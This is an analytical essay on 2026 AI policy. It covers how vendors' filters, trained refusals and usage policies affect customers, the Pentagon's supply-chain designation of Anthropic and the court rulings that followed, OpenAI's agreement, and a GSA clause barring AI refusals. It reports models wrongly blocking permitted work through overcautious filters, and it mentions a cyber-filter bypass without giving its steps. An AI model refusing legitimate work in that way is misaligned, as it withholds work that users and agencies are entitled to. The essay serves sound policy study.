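The new policy on vulnerabilities was a reversal. In June, a technique for making Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities led to an export ban and then to a special classifier. Two months after the model returned, Anthropic let everyone do much the same thing. Customers wanted to find flaws in their own software, and they could already do so with Opus 5. The government may also have come to accept that weaker models could do the same work, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the government approved the change.

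Customers probably had some influence, since Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to their feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users were trying to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. This is one businessman's account, and it describes a risk of losing customers rather than of facing breach-of-contract claims.

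Fable 5.1's filters still triggered more often than Opus 5's, so a company buying both models under one contract would get stricter filtering on the more capable one. Greater fear of misuse can explain this difference, but a contract that covers both models can't.

The remaining mistakes also affected the model's benchmark scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the cyber filter, and paddo points out that none of the tasks involve cybersecurity. The gap is between three and four tasks, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could account for some of it.

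### The data retention rule

Customers' contracts seem to have influenced one of Anthropic's other safeguards more directly than any threshold. At launch, Anthropic required that everything customers sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be kept for 30 days, even if it was sent through another company's cloud. Anthropic said it needed the data to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, and promised not to use it for training. Many businesses want a vendor to keep no data at all, and the new rule overrode any such arrangement for these models. Forrester, a research firm that advises corporate buyers, warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring could bring government visibility.

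In September, Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, in industries including banking and healthcare, and let eligible ones use Fable 5.1 with no data retention until the system was ready.

The customers' objections changed who holds the records but not how readily the filter acts. But a vendor with fewer records has less evidence for correcting its mistakes, so it may have to keep a wide safety margin for longer, or rely more on blocking requests in real time because it can't investigate them afterwards. Customers who insist on privacy could therefore get more false positives, unless the new system lets Anthropic learn enough from data it doesn't hold.

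### Who gets the looser filters

Access to Mythos 5 depended on who the customer was and what it planned to do. Anthropic charged the same price for it as for Fable 5, so it wasn't selling looser filters for a higher fee. The first users were existing partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only once the government approved this on 26 June.

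In September, Anthropic set out two routes to Mythos 5.1. The Life Sciences Verification Program relaxed only the biology filters for approved researchers. The Cyber Verification Program already offered weaker models with looser cyber filters, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos soon. At the time, only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic was working with the government to include others. A careful foreign laboratory could therefore face stricter filters than an American one doing the same research.

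One vendor is therefore setting different filters for different customers, which is the pattern the first section proposed as a test, but vetting explains the difference better than contract terms do. The one partial exception is Claude Security, which any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use to have Mythos 5.1 scan its code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. The contract gives these customers the benefit of a less filtered model, but only for this purpose, because they can't send Mythos their own prompts through the product.

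Anthropic continued this approach with Fable 5.2 in November. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had recently expanded both verification programmes, while Fable kept strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. It also cut the price of both models by a fifth, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations doing biomedical or security research could apply for Mythos to get around wrong blocks, which helps an established laboratory much more than a student with the same question.

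## Government contracts that limit a vendor's power to refuse

Anthropic lets some vetted customers use models with looser filters, but it chooses those customers and decides what they can do. Earlier in 2026, the US Department of War (the Pentagon) demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic insisted on keeping two contractual prohibitions, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. That dispute had almost nothing to do with safety filters, but in March another federal agency drafted a purchasing clause that would have affected them directly by barring AI systems from refusing government requests on the basis of a vendor's own policies.

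### Policy, training and filter

A vendor can restrict what customers do with a model in three ways. A usage policy lists things the customer promises not to do, but stops nothing unless someone enforces it. A trained refusal happens when the model declines a request because the vendor trained it to. A safety filter works outside the model and can block a request that the model would have answered. A vendor can rewrite a policy or move a filter's threshold quickly, but changing a trained refusal usually means training a new version of the model.

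The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes which of these applied to the Pentagon. The commercial version of Claude has all three. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and attack it without a human decision.

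Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two prohibitions, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. Only Claude's training could have stopped a request, so the two sides had no filter threshold to argue about.

### The two prohibitions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons on its own, given how serious a mistake could be, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

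The Pentagon objected to a supplier being able to withhold a function that the military is using. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the prohibitions. If that account is accurate, the worry is understandable, since a commander under attack can't wait for a software company's approval.

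An incident in January 2026 added to the distrust. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon did not identify any step Anthropic took to stop this use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to it.

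On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. He said that if the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

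Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude, so it evidently considered the risk tolerable in the short term.

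### The California ruling

The narrower of the two laws covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit this definition. In her view, Congress wrote the law to address covert acts, not "overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

Much of the ruling concerns what Anthropic could physically do. Michael had warned of back doors, but the government later stopped relying on that claim. Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it has been delivered to a national security system. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to supply a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

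Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, to say they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The government admitted that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court the same in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

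The ruling didn't end the exclusion, because the designation under the second law was still in force. A week later Michael said Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

### The appeals ruling

The second law, passed in 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" its function. Challenges go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

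In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary from a technology trade association, reports that the majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their neutral dictionary meanings, roughly "control" and "decline to allow". Anthropic's good intentions therefore didn't matter, because the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

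The majority also responded to the point that Anthropic can't alter a delivered model. It said that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions "trapped in amber". The concern is reasonable, since testing could miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so Anthropic couldn't impose one in the middle of an operation.

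The two courts were partly considering different kinds of restriction. Lin treated the usage policy as a promise that Anthropic couldn't enforce, while Katsas treated it as a sign of what Anthropic might train into Claude. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused, the clearest known example of this happening to a government user. The example gives little support to either reading, because the agency was using the commercial version, which has both trained refusals and filters, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

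The majority relied on timing in its free speech analysis. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only after the negotiations failed, according to the passages in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). But Anthropic refused the term and made its criticisms public in the same weeks, so the timing also fits Lin's conclusion.

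Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so means deliberate subversion by deceit. In her view, it doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

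Her objection matters for filters because almost any blocking filter would meet the majority's definition. Vendors build filters to control a product by making it decline some requests. The law requires the Secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining each use of Claude. A vendor with a strict filter would then depend mainly on the Secretary's own judgement for protection.

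On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed pro-government rulings (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). After the California ruling, Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

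### OpenAI keeps control of its filters

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The agreement permits use "for all lawful purposes", according to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Its limits on weapons mostly follow existing rules. The Pentagon can't use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even where the law didn't require it. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, which is closer to what Anthropic had wanted.

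OpenAI gave up less control over filters than Anthropic had. It says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning its technical safeguards. It runs the models only in the cloud, can run and update its own classifiers, and won't supply versions without safety training. OpenAI also said that other AI companies had weakened their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That claim matches the court's description of Claude Gov.

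However, the contract passages that OpenAI published don't mention classifiers. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI could cite its discretion, and the published wording doesn't settle which would prevail. The wording does tie lawful use to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which might help OpenAI. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater", though his company had just lost the business to OpenAI.

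If OpenAI's account is right, it has more power to interrupt a military user than Anthropic did, because OpenAI can change a live filter, while Anthropic has no access to a model after delivery. The Pentagon nonetheless found OpenAI's terms easier to accept, which suggests it cared less about a vendor's technical power to withhold a function than about who had the authority to decide which uses were allowed. Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions. The Pentagon may also have trusted OpenAI more.

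### The draft purchasing clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a draft contract clause for AI on 6 March. Law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Anthropic dispute as background to the clause, though GSA dated the clause February.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under its terms, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but this would not have required "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights".

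That exception puts most of the pressure on filters. A vendor could defend a trained refusal by saying that only retraining would remove it, but it would have no such defence for a filter, which it can switch off or set to a higher threshold without changing the main model. Loosening the filter to comply would also cost the vendor less than building a more accurate one. The draft deals with usage policies separately, by overriding any vendor terms that conflict with it.

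| Term | Usage policy | Trained refusal | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's demand to Anthropic | Removes the last two prohibitions | Not clearly covered | Claude Gov had none that could block |
| OpenAI's agreement | Allows all lawful purposes, within stated limits | OpenAI keeps it | OpenAI runs and updates it |
| GSA's March draft | Overrides it | Forbids it, but requires no retraining | Forbids blocks based on the vendor's discretionary policies |

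The draft doesn't define "discretionary". A block that the law requires presumably isn't discretionary, but mistaken blocks are harder to classify. If a biology filter blocks a public-health official's question about a virus, the vendor could argue that it never meant its policy to forbid such questions. The agency could reply that the filter exists only because of the policy. If the agency is right, every such block would breach the contract, whereas a wrong block normally costs Google or Microsoft nothing under their uptime guarantees. The draft sets no financial penalty per block, but it lets the government suspend the system until the vendor fixes performance problems.

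Other parts of the draft would have made filtering easier to see. Systems that use intermediate steps such as reasoning or retrieval would have to record when and why they sent a request to a different model, which should expose a fallback. Vendors would have to report within seven days any change that materially weakened safety guardrails. The draft does not require them to report a stricter filter, though that would lead to more refusals. An agency and a vendor could agree to change the paragraph on refusals for a particular order, so a cautious agency could keep the filters it wanted.

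Industry objected strongly. GSA left the clause out of its next contract update and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. It asked for comments by early August, including on whether the new version addressed complaints that the first draft was too broad.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the new version drops the licence for any lawful purpose. Agencies could use a model only for the work in the contract, and only with its commercially available features. Those features presumably come with the commercial filters, so the change looks like a substantial retreat. The summary doesn't mention whether the ban on refusals survived. If it did, it would be in tension with the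 limit to commercial features.

### One filter for everyone, or a government version

A vendor faced with such terms could loosen its filters for all customers or make a looser version for the government. Anthropic had already made a looser version, Claude Gov, which had no blocking filter, while the commercial version kept its filter. When the CDC ran into refusals, Anthropic adapted the model's use to that agency's work. The government has also shown that it doesn't want looser filters for everyone, since in June it forced Fable 5 off the market over a bypass of its cyber filter.

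Separate settings make sense under the first section's cost model. Its 1.1% threshold might suit an ordinary customer, but if a wrong block during a military operation costs ten times as much as a miss, the threshold rises to about 91%. No single threshold could suit both customers, and a vendor can usually give each its own at little expense.

Weakening trained refusals for the government is more likely to affect other customers, because the refusals are part of the model and a vendor has to either maintain a second version or weaken them for everyone. GSA's draft reduced the pressure to do either by not requiring retraining. It also gave the government exclusive use of any custom model or configuration made for it, so a vendor couldn't have sold the same loosened setup to a bank.

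Smaller companies could still spread the effect. Under the March draft, a contractor was responsible for the AI it bought from a vendor, even if it didn't control the filters. It would have had to either persuade the vendor to offer a government setting or choose a model with weaker filters. A small vendor that couldn't afford to support two versions might then loosen its only one. The June version divides the duties among four roles, from the company that trains the model to the one that delivers the finished product, which should make it clearer who has to do what.

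The supply chain designation also affects companies outside government. Defence contractors can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, and those that want a single model for everything might drop it from their civilian work too. But Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over restrictions in its usage policy, and OpenAI won a contract while keeping control of its filters. A vendor that wants to avoid losing government business as Anthropic did therefore has more reason to give up contractual prohibitions than to loosen its filters.

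A separate government version protects other customers from looser filtering, but it doesn't address the misuse and error that vendors say their controls prevent. A filter can catch a soldier's careless request as well as a stranger's malicious one. If the government itself misuses the model, for instance to watch its own citizens, the people harmed are not parties to the contract and may never find out. Without a filter or a usage policy, they depend on the law, the model's training and officials who follow the rules.
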